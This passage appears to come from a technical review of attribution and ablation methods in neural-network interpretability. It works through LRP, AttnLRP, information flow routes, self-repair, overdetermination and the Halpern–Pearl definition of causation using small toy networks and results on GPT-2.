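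LRP and zero ablation can disagree when the network contains a ReLU. In the OR network, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), suppose a = 1 and b = 0. The ReLU's value is 0, so LRP assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and 0 to a. But setting a to 0 turns the ReLU on and lowers y from 1 to 0, so a scores 1 under zero ablation. Hall calls cases like this double prevention, because a prevents the ReLU from preventing the output. LRP's score of 0 is a false negative as a measure of dependence, but it correctly measures how much of the output a produced.

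Biases, the constants a network adds, also complicate dividing the output into shares. The AND network y = ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 when a = b = 1. If the bias gets a share, a and b get 1 each and the bias gets −1. If the researcher divides the output among the inputs only, a and b get 0.5 each. The computation is the same either way, so researchers have to choose a convention and report it, as they do with the replacement value in ablation.

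LRP can also score internal components. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to rank attention heads by stopping the backward pass at the layer of interest rather than at the input words. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) ran an early sanity check on LRP and seven related methods, replacing trained weights with random ones to see whether the explanations changed, as they should. Only DeepLIFT passed. Failing this check counts against a method even by the standard of production, because changing the weights changes what the components pass on. But some of these methods pass back only positive shares, so the result may not apply to every later set of rules.

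### From attention weights to AttnLRP

An attention head's weights are an incomplete measure of contribution because they ignore the size of the vectors that the head averages. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review two studies from 2019 that challenged the use of attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace found that very different weights could lead to identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that removing highly weighted tokens often made little difference.

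LRP has to divide the credit for the product between the weight and the vector, because both depend on the input, and the rule for sums does not cover this case. CP-LRP (2022) treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the credit back through the vectors. AttnLRP (2024) assigns half to the weights and half to the vectors. If a head attends to two positions with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and the vectors are the single numbers 4 and 8, the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 3 + 2 = 5. CP-LRP assigns 3 and 2 to the vectors. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 1 to the vectors and the same amounts to their weights.

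AttnLRP then passes the weights' shares back through softmax to the scores from which the head calculated them. If Zᵢ is a position's score, Aᵢ its weight and Rᵢ the weight's share, the position's score gets

Zᵢ × (Rᵢ − Aᵢ × ΣR).

Scores of 1.1 and 0 produce weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The first score's share is 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5), or about −0.41, and the second's is 0. The negative sign makes sense because raising the first score moves weight from the 8 to the 4, which lowers the output. But this step receives a total of 2.5 and passes on only −0.41. You et al. describe AttnLRP's rules as conserving shares locally, which can be true here only if a leftover term, such as a bias, absorbs the difference.

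Speed is one attraction of these methods. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) calculates AttnLRP-style scores for all inputs in a single backward pass, by multiplying each input by a modified gradient. (A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a value changes.)

You et al. tested how well the faster scores match the effects of removing words one at a time in BERT, an older language model they had trained to classify film reviews. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which skips the softmax step. On another, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. They treat removal as the ground truth, so they count the mismatch as error in the scores. But if the scores are meant to show which words helped produce the output, a low correlation is not necessarily an error, because removal can miss words that contributed, as it does in cases of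 overdetermination. The correlations do show that AttnLRP is not a reliable way to predict the effect of removing a word in this model.

### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use contributions to find a circuit for each prediction. Their method also searches backward, starting from the final state of the residual stream and examining the terms that were added to form it. It keeps each term whose importance exceeds a chosen threshold in the graph, then continues the search from where that term came from. An MLP block counts as one term. An attention block gives one term for each combination of head and position, which is the attention weight times the transformed vector from that position. The method treats the attention weights as constants, so the routes show what a head moved but not why it attended where it did.

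Importance depends on how close a term is to the sum. If the terms z₁, z₂, … add up to s, the proximity of a term is

max(|s| − |zⱼ − s|, 0),

where |·| adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives the importances, which add up to 1. A term equal to the whole sum has the highest possible proximity, and one that points the opposite way has 0.

This gives an odd result in the erasure example if all three values feed into a single sum of 2. The proximities are 2 − 1 = 1 for a, 0 for b and 2 − 0 = 2 for c. The method would therefore keep a and drop b, even though b cancels a.

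| Component | DLA | Zero ablation | LRP | Information flow routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| b = −a | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| c = 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |

A score of 0 for b is a false negative by every standard considered so far, because y would be 5 without b, and b added −3 to the sum. Real networks add terms layer by layer and in hundreds of dimensions, but the formula still ignores terms that mostly cancel others.

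Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with circuits that others had found by patching. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted mostly of heads from the known circuit. They also included several heads that were active on nearly every prompt. These disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a second set of prompts, in which no name repeats. Patching leaves out such general-purpose heads automatically. They belong in the explanation if the question is what produced the answer, but not if it is what made the answer differ from another.

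A second comparison used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 45. The earlier patching study had used a starting year ending in 01 as its contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important for that contrast, which makes sense because the model still has to avoid 00. With a starting year ending in 00, the heads that handle "greater than" became less important. They take this as evidence that patching is fragile. The result also fits the less critical view that each contrast measures something different.

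The method needs no paired inputs and only one run of the model. Ferrando and Voita report that it took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 IOI examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. This let them study general text in Llama 2, a larger model. Some of the heads that mattered most for addition in that model were among the least important on ordinary web text. *The Same But Different* (2024) applies both this method and path patching to multilingual models, and reports that this method tends to find larger circuits with more generic components.

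### Should equivalent networks get equal scores?

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) propose an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires any method for scoring inputs to give identical scores for functionally equivalent networks. They reason that dividing credit for an output among the inputs does not involve the network's internal details. Training could also find either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and they consider it undesirable for the scores to depend on which one it finds.

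They illustrate the axiom with two networks:

- f = ReLU(h), where h = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)
- g = ReLU(k), where k = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)

The values of h and k differ only when x₁ is less than 1. In that case neither is above 0, so f and g are both 0. The networks are therefore equivalent. When x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1.

DeepLIFT compares the output with its value at a reference input, here (0, 0), and divides the difference among the inputs. In f, h rises from −1 to 1, with x₁ contributing 3 and x₂ contributing −1. The output rises by only 1, half as much as h, so DeepLIFT halves these contributions to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, k rises from 0 to 1, with x₁ contributing 2 and x₂ contributing −1. The output also rises by 1, so the scores stay at 2 and −1.

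| Method | Scores for x₁ and x₂ in f | Scores for x₁ and x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, biases take no share | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, biases take a share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues report that DeepLIFT and LRP give the inputs different scores in the two networks, while their own method, integrated gradients, gives them the same scores. For LRP, the scores differ only if biases get no share of the attribution. If biases do get a share, the bias gets −1 in each network and the inputs get the same scores in both.

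The axiom suits the purpose that Sundararajan and colleagues had in mind, which was to understand input-output behaviour. They acknowledge that they did not address the logic the network employs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) warns that scores that violate the axiom may carry information about the network's architecture. For a researcher who wants to know how a network works, that information is useful. A second OR network shows why:

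y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1).

This network gives the same outputs as the first OR network on all four combinations of 0 and 1. With a = 1 and b = 0, it calculates 1 − 0 = 1, and LRP assigns the whole 1 to a. In the first network, LRP assigned 0 to a, because a only prevented a subtraction. Zero ablation gives a score of 1 in both networks, so it does not reveal the difference.

Equal scores may be impossible for internal components. The erasure network y = a + b + c always gives the same output as the network y = c, but the second network has no component b to score.

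This defence does not justify every difference in scores, though. You and colleagues multiply 2, 3 and 4 in two different orders, both of which give 24. AttnLRP splits each product equally between its two factors, so (2 × 3) × 4 gives the inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12, while 2 × (3 × 4) gives them 12, 6 and 6. The order of multiplication is a real difference in mechanism, but the 4 gets the larger share in the first case only because it enters last, and it's hard to see why that should make it more important. You and colleagues found the same problem in two small image classifiers that had identical weights and outputs but multiplied the matrices in their attention step in different orders. The correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79.

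Scores can differ even within one network, as the two versions of LRP do on f. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that scores for a language model's inputs have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies the question, including which parts can receive a share. In one of Nguyen's experiments, a model answered factual questions one token at a time. When every earlier token could receive a share, the model's own previous output got 29% and the factual question got 25%. The model had written those earlier tokens in response to the question, so the question's smaller share doesn't show that it mattered less.

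## When do counterfactual measures miss a part that matters?

Counterfactual measures compare two runs of a network, one of them with a component changed, so the component scores 0 whenever the two outputs match. The outputs can match because the component does nothing, because another component already has the same effect, because a backup component compensates for the change, or because two effects of the change cancel. In the last three cases, a score of 0 may be a false negative.

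### Two causes at once

Let both inputs of the OR network be 1. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

| Removed | y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 | |
| a | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 − ReLU(0) = 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 | 1 |

Mueller illustrates this problem, called overdetermination, with an example from Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and the bottle shatters. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have shattered. The shattering therefore does not depend on either throw, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

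A score of 0 for a is correct if taking part means that the output would have been different without a, but it is a false negative if taking part means being active and enough to produce the output alone. The score would also mislead someone who wanted to disable the behaviour, because removing a and b together disables it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that even if worse performance after an ablation shows that a component has a role, unchanged performance may not show that it has none.

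Contribution measures can also miss parts that matter. In this network, LRP also gives a and b scores of 0, because all they do is keep the ReLU off. In the second OR network, y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1), LRP gives them 0.5 each if biases take no share. Shapley values and Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation give a and b some credit in both networks.

Networks rarely contain exact OR gates, but Mueller points out that a curve that flattens out has much the same effect. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to z, and the output is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which levels off near 1. The output is 0.9997 with both neurons, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with neither. Each neuron scores only 0.018, the drop from removing it alone, although removing both lowers the output by 0.5. A researcher who keeps only components with scores above 0.05 would discard both.

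Two components may also look redundant only because the data are narrow. In another of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geography terms, another detects political terms, and both help the model predict the names of countries. On questions that contain both kinds of term, either neuron may be enough. More varied questions would show that the two neurons respond to different terms.

### A cause with a backup

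Suppose instead that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through empty air. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Philosophers call this preemption. A small network has the same structure:

p = x, q = k × ReLU(x − p), y = p + q.

When x is 1, p is 1 and q is 0, so y is 1. If a researcher sets p to 0, q rises to the constant k, which is therefore the strength of the backup.

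| Strength k | y with p removed | Score of p | Score of q | y with both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Mueller writes that simple ablations would discover the preempting cause, here p, but not the backup. In the table, this holds only when the backup compensates in part. If k is 1, p also scores 0, as in the story of the rocks, where stopping Suzy would not have saved the bottle. If k is greater than 1, p's score is negative, as though p had been lowering the output.

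Contribution measures handle this case well. Direct logit attribution attributes the whole output to p and none to q. A researcher can get the same score for p by removing p while holding q at its normal value of 0, because y then falls to 0. This score is the direct effect of p. Holding the other part fixed does not help with overdetermination. In the OR network, b is already at its normal value when the researcher removes a, so the score for a is still 0.

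The score of 0 for q is less clearly a mistake, because q passes nothing on in the normal run and so takes no part in producing the output. But someone who wants to know what would keep the behaviour going if p were damaged needs to find q.

### Self-repair in language models

The circuit that Wang and colleagues (2022) described for the IOI task includes such backups. Three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small help write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads can do much of the same work. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well the backups compensate. The logit difference between the correct name and the competing one was 2.57 in the intact model, and removing all three name movers changed it by only 0.28, about 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

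Joint damage that exceeds the sum of the separate effects suggests an OR-like arrangement. Joint damage can also be smaller than that sum. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) examines components that make models overstate their confidence, and reports that ablating the top ten together had markedly less effect than the sum of their separate effects. This also happens in the AND network, where removing either input lowers the output by 1 and removing both lowers it by the same amount, and in a chain where one component only passes on another's value.

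In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named a more general form of compensation the Hydra effect. Mueller treats both this effect and the backup heads as preemption. Researchers now usually call this compensation self-repair.

A year later, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair was limited to narrow tasks. They ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution, and found self-repair there too. The models usually restored only part of a head's original direct effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and was sometimes too large. In the toy network, k would therefore usually be below 1, change with the input and occasionally exceed 1. Most heads that matter would then get a score that is too low, but not exactly 0.

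*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) expresses Rushing and Nanda's way of measuring self-repair as

change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair.

With k = 0.5, removing p changes y by −0.5, which is −1 + 0.5.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream. Suppose the stream is (8, 6), normalisation divides it by its length, 10, and the output is the first number of the result, 0.8. Removing a head that contributed (5, 2) leaves (3, 4), which has length 5, so the output becomes 3/5 = 0.6. With the old divisor of 10, it would have been 0.3. The head's direct effect is therefore 0.5, but ablation lowers the output by only 0.2, because rescaling restores the other 0.3 without any change in other components.

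Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to sparse sets of neurons that perform what they call anti-erasure. These neurons normally remove part of what the head wrote, and they remove less when the head is removed. The erasure network, with a = 3 and b = −a, is an extreme case because removing a also removes the −3 that b would have added.

Training can strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that fine-tuning on the IOI task increased self-repair after one head was ablated. The paper hypothesizes that the number of backup heads grew, but says this needs more work.

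Similar results for learned features are less clear. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names on the IOI task. Removing 15 of them lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33, and accuracy from 100% to 98.4%. The paper attributes these small drops to redundant pathways. But removing one of these features lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer, and did almost nothing on other prompts. If the test set contained many names that the 15 features did not cover, the average drop would have been small even without redundancy.

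### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components in self-repair are active all along, rather than backups that switch on after ablation. On their account, these components counteract another component's signal in the normal run, and ablation only removes that signal. They call these components counterweights.

A single ablation doesn't show whether a component switches on or responds in proportion to the signal, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal's strength. They gave four instruction-tuned models pairs of statements that differed only in that one was true and the other false. In each model, they identified one or two "core" neurons that accounted for 52.7% to 56.6% of the model's ability to tell the statements apart. They then set these neurons to values on a scale λ, where +1 is the normal value,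 −1 is the value on the other statement in the pair, and 0 is the midpoint.

If a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, its value at λ is 4 + 2λ. Zero ablation would set it to 0, which corresponds to λ = −2 and goes past its value on the false statement. Two common ablation methods can therefore change the same neuron by very different amounts.

For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much it supported the correct verdict at each dose. To do this, they replaced its value with its value on the other statement, with the core neurons set to the matching dose there. They found that the results lay close to a straight line,

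support = own + γλ,

where "own" is a constant for information that does not come from the core. A negative γ marks a counterweight, and a positive γ marks a "relay" that passes the core's signal on. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from 0, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, so the law holds only between −1 and 1.

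A component whose support changes linearly with λ may still be a backup. In the toy network with k = 1, let x be 1 for one statement and 0 for the other. As λ goes from 1 to 0 to −1, the support from q rises linearly from 0 to 0.5 to 1, although q is inactive in the normal run. Better evidence against a backup is that some components opposed the correct verdict before any change. In Gemma, one neuron's support was −2.1 in the normal run and rose to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. In Llama, the corresponding figures were only −0.10 and +0.25. Other components had no effect in the normal run, so they could still be backups that respond gradually.

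Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This figure may not apply to other components, because the effect of rescaling depends on how much of the stream's length a component supplies.

They claim that self-repair has one explanation, whereas Rushing and Nanda had concluded that it probably has several. On the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes two kinds of response in one model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads one at a time, backup heads responded more strongly, while "copy suppression" heads, which lower the logits of tokens the model is about to copy, almost stopped suppressing them.

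The two kinds of head also reacted differently when the researchers left the retrieval heads in place and removed only their direct contribution to the input of selected later heads. The backup heads hardly responded, or contributed slightly less, while the copy suppression heads contributed more. Losing that direct input was therefore not enough to activate the backup heads. One label may still fit both kinds of head, but they seem to work by different mechanisms.

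### When dependence does not carry along a chain

Changing A may not change C, even if changing A changes B and changing B changes C. Hall's hiker and boulder are an example. Let A be 1 if the boulder rolls, B be 1 if the hiker ducks, and C be 1 if the hiker survives, with B = A and C = 1 − ReLU(A − B).

- If the boulder rolls, A = 1, B = 1 and C = 1.
- If the boulder rolls but the hiker does not duck, A = 1, B = 0 and C = 0.
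- If the boulder never rolls, A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1.

The boulder creates a danger and also triggers the response that removes it, so C is 1 whether or not the boulder rolls. Similarly, in the erasure network, y depends on b and b depends on a, but removing a leaves y at 2.

Mueller takes from Joseph Halpern (2016) a set of conditions under which dependence does carry along the chain. There must be two values of A, a₁ and a₂, such that:

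1. setting A to a₁ makes B equal b₁;
2. setting B to b₁ makes C equal c₁;
3. setting A to a₂ makes B equal b₂;
4. having A at a₂ and B at b₂ makes C equal c₂;
5. c₁ and c₂ are different.

For the hiker, let a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0. Then b₁ = 1 and c₁ = 1, while b₂ = 0 and c₂ = 1. All the conditions hold except the last.

Halpern also gives a simpler guarantee. Dependence carries over if A can bring about every value of B and every causal path from A to C runs through B. The boulder can produce both ducking and not ducking, but the guarantee does not apply because the boulder also has a path to the hiker that bypasses the ducking.

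Mueller expects both sets of conditions to fail in most networks. Many neurons influence B at once, so A alone will seldom determine B's value. Many paths from A to C also usually bypass B. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is a bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as a single part.

Even when dependence carries over, it can become too small to notice. If A supplies a fifth of B's value and B supplies a fifth of the output, A supplies 4% of the output through B. A researcher who keeps only components that supply more than 5% of the output will keep B and discard A, even though each link is well above the threshold.

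This kind of loss may explain why Mueller found nothing leading into the "next item in a sequence" feature in Pythia 70M until measuring effects on the feature itself. That measurement revealed a chain of number detectors over three layers, which respond first to single numbers, then to sequences in any order, then to increasing sequences. A parallel chain starts with a feature for all commas and narrows to commas within lists of numbers. Mueller concluded from these earlier features that the "next item" feature responds mainly to numbers, rather than to ordered lists in general.

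The experiment shows that a circuit for the output can leave out parts that help explain it. It does not show whether their effects on the output cancelled out or were just small. It also shows a drawback of including every local dependency. The new circuit contained features that respond to numbers in citations, which probably reflect the test data more than how the model continues a sequence. Mueller recommends keeping some local dependencies and using more varied data to filter out the rest. Components that affect the output directly may be enough for someone who only wants to know which parts to edit or remove.

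### Removing components together

Removing several components at once can reveal overdetermination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Testing pairs would find a and b in the OR network, but if three components were each enough alone, every pair would still score 0.

The search is much cheaper if the researcher already knows one of the causes. Gong and colleagues remove a known set of components S and measure how much the effect of every other component grows:

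score of u = (effect of removing u after S) − (effect of removing u alone).

They measure an effect's size over the model's whole output distribution rather than with one logit difference. In the toy network with k = 1, let S contain only p. Removing q alone doesn't change y, but removing q after p lowers y from 1 to 0, so q's effect grows from 0 to 1.

No score computed from the intact model one component at a time can always do this. Suppose we add a component n that is always 0, so that y = p + q + n. In the normal run, q and n are both 0, so removing either changes nothing, and raising either by a small amount raises y by the same amount. The two components differ only once p is removed.

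Gong and colleagues tested the method by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. They scored the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their method scored 0.941, while the best measure computed on the intact model, a corrected gradient estimate, scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, their method's score fell to 0.40, so it was responding to which heads were missing rather than to damage in general. When they removed the name movers and held the heads the method had found at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply, which suggests that those heads were compensating for the missing name movers.

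Each candidate needs only two extra evaluations of the model. The main limitation is that the researcher has to supply S. This is easier for preemption, where the main cause often has a visible effect, than for strict overdetermination, where every cause scores 0 and the researcher has no indication of where to start. A task-specific measure close to the one that originally identified the backups did slightly better, at 0.971, but it requires knowing which two names to compare.

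Testing components in groups can also save time. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, ablate neurons in large groups and split a group only if it could contain a neuron with a strong effect. If k of N neurons have strong effects, the number of ablations grows roughly as k log(N/k) + k. With 4 such neurons among 4,096 and logarithms to base 2, this is 4 × 10 + 4 = 44, up to a constant factor. In comparisons with exhaustive search, the method found 97.0% of the neurons with the largest effects with 2.14% of the computation.

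But Sovrano and colleagues search for neurons that have an effect when ablated alone. If a group contains a and b from the OR network, ablating the group lowers y, but once the search separates them, ablating either one has no effect. Group testing therefore takes little compute but does not solve overdetermination.

Another strategy is to start with a claim that certain parts are unimportant and look for a combination of removals that disproves it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into simple pieces and requires the output to stay the same under every combination of full and partial removals of the unimportant ones. There are too many combinations to test, so the method samples some at random and uses gradients to search for those that change the output most. If a researcher had called a and b unimportant because each scored 0, the worst combination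 would remove both and show that the claim was wrong.

Sometimes what the components represent already shows which ones to remove together. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a nat is a unit of log probability). The paper explains that training had spread the feature across many units, and recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once.

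### Adding activity as well as removing it

A researcher can avoid testing combinations by starting from a run in which neither cause is active. In the OR network with a = b = 0, the output is 0, and setting either input to 1 changes the output to 1. Mueller therefore recommends injecting high values into inactive components as well as ablating active ones, and counting a component as a cause if either change has an effect. But with injection, components like r in the first toy network can also count as causes, even though they only could have changed the output and in fact did nothing.

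Noising and denoising serve these two roles when there are two paired inputs. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Hang Chen and colleagues sort connections into gates by comparing a circuit found by noising with one of about the same size found by denoising.

| Gate | Output | Noising score of a | Denoising score of a | Circuits that contain the connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
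| AND | ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | Noising only |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | 0 | 1 | Denoising only |
| ADDER | a + b | 1 | 1 | Both |

Most circuit searches use only noising. If a greedy search on the OR network removes a first, the output doesn't change, so the search leaves a out of the circuit. Removing b then changes the output, so the search keeps b. In the reverse order, it would keep a instead. Either circuit reproduces the output but is incomplete. A method that scores each connection with all the others intact finds neither a nor b.

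Chen and colleagues added denoising to three search methods and tested them on GPT-2 small. They measured completeness by ablating each circuit, so lower accuracy means that the circuit had included more of what the model needs. These are the results for circuits of 1,000 connections on the IOI task:

| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (greedy search) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
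| EAP (gradient estimate) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning (learned selection) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Denoising alone gives most of the improvement, but its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour less well because they miss parts of AND gates. The combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising and varied less between runs with different random seeds. The procedure takes at most twice as long as the original search, whereas testing every combination of N components takes 2ᴺ ablations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper that, without a significant gain in faithfulness, it is hard to show directly that the combined circuits are better.

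The labels can also be wrong. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Changing either input of an XOR gate changes its output, whether both inputs start at 0 or both start at 1, so the procedure would label it an ADDER.

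The procedure does not find inactive backups either. In the preemption network, q is 0 whether x is 1 or 0, so swapping its value between the two runs changes nothing in either direction. Finding q still requires removing p first.

### Has anyone found strict overdetermination?

Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Redundancy is common, and backup heads are examples of preemption, but when several components have the same effect, their effects usually add, so each component has a measurable score of its own.

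The OR gates of Chen and colleagues come close to a counterexample. For pairs of connections their procedure labelled OR, the receiving component's effect on the output was 0.28 with both connections intact, 0.27 with either one removed and 0 with both removed. This pattern is hard to explain as preemption, because Chen and colleagues removed connections rather than whole components. In the preemption network, cutting only the connection from p to y leaves p at 1, so q stays at 0 and y falls to 0.

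However, this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, and concerns the inputs to individual components rather than the whole behaviour. Chen and colleagues also found that ADDER gates contribute much more to the output than OR gates, which agrees with Mueller's view that most effects are additive. His caveat about large models therefore still seems to apply.

Even if strict overdetermination is rare, missing a few components may still matter. Mueller argues that the missing ones may not be a random sample, because models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The IOI results give this some support. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads (which detect repeated text) feeding one later head, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. A search that uses only noising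 would therefore tend to understate how many heads share a function.

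## How should credit be divided among parts that act together?

When both inputs of the OR network are 1, they seem to share the credit for the output, even though the output would be the same if only one of them were 1. Two well-developed theories address how to assign this credit. Actual causation, which comes from philosophy and computer science, classifies each component as a cause or non-cause of what happened in a particular run. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each component a number, and the numbers add up to the change in the output.

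### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Let φ be a statement about the output, such as "y is at least 1", and let X be a set of one or more components with actual values x. Then X = x is a cause of φ if:

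1. X = x and φ are both true in the actual run;
2. there are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other components with actual values w, such that φ is false under do(X = x′, W = w);
3. no smaller subset of X meets the first two conditions.

Each member of X is then "part of a cause". If W is empty, the second condition is the ordinary test of whether the output depends on X. Otherwise, the researcher must freeze the components in W at the values they had in the actual run.

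In the OR network with a = b = 1, changing a to 0 leaves y at 1, whether or not we freeze b. The same is true of b, so neither input is a cause alone. Changing both lowers y to 0, so the pair is the cause and each input is part of it. In the AND network, changing either input lowers y to 0. Each input is therefore a cause, and the pair fails the third condition.

The 2001 and 2005 versions allow the researcher to set b to 0 before checking whether y depends on a, so each input is a cause in both networks under these versions. Halpern considers it an advantage that the new version separates the two cases, but grants that calling each input a cause of the OR output is also appealing.

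The definition also handles preemption. In the earlier preemption network with k = 1, y falls to 0 if we set p to 0 and freeze q at its actual value of 0, so p is a cause of y being at least 1. The backup q is not a cause, because q cannot be negative and raising it only raises y. Halpern treats Suzy and Billy the same way. If we freeze the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

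The causes depend on how φ is worded. If φ were "y is exactly 1", q = 0 would also be a cause, because any other value of q would change y.

### What the verdict depends on

Whether an input is a cause or only part of one can depend on which steps of the calculation count as components. The second OR network,

y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1),

has two ReLUs, with values 2 and 1 when a = b = 1. If we freeze the second ReLU at 1 and set a to 0, y becomes 1 − 1 = 0. So a is a cause by itself in this network, provided that the ReLUs count as components. In the first OR network, freezing the only ReLU at 0 keeps y at 1, so a remains part of a cause.

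Halpern discusses a similar change in an example where either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough to start a forest fire. Adding variables for how the fire started (lightning only, match only or both) changes the lightning from part of a cause into a cause. He defends this by saying that someone who includes those variables presumably cares about the mechanism. The definition can therefore give different results for networks with identical outputs, which makes it partly intensional.

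Which parts count as causes can also depend on the available replacement values. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her dose alone would save Bob, so Julie alone is the cause of his death. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, saving Bob requires changing both doses, so Jane becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie could have done instead. In a neural network, the researcher sets a component's alternatives by choosing its replacement values.

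Freezing components can also give a surprising result when two effects cancel. In the erasure network, a = 3, b = −a, c = 2 and y = a + b + c. If we freeze b at −3 and set a to 0, y falls from 2 to −1. So a counts as a cause of y being at least 2, even though y is 2 for every value of a when b responds normally. In Halpern's example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and this leads an assassin to add poison that he would otherwise have left out. The antidote counts as a cause of the victim's survival under all three versions of the definition. Halpern accepts that this seems unreasonable and appeals to a ranking of how normal different situations are.

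Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, worry that researchers develop such definitions by fitting them to known examples and revising them when someone finds a counterexample. Most of the examples are binary, so there is less evidence about how well the definitions work for variables with many values, which include most components of a neural network. Albantakis and colleagues propose an alternative that considers all possible states of the other variables rather than searching for one revealing case.

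### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned actual causation into a score. If a component is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other components that must change from their actual values before the output depends on this one. A component that is not a cause scores 0. In an 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter's responsibility is 1.

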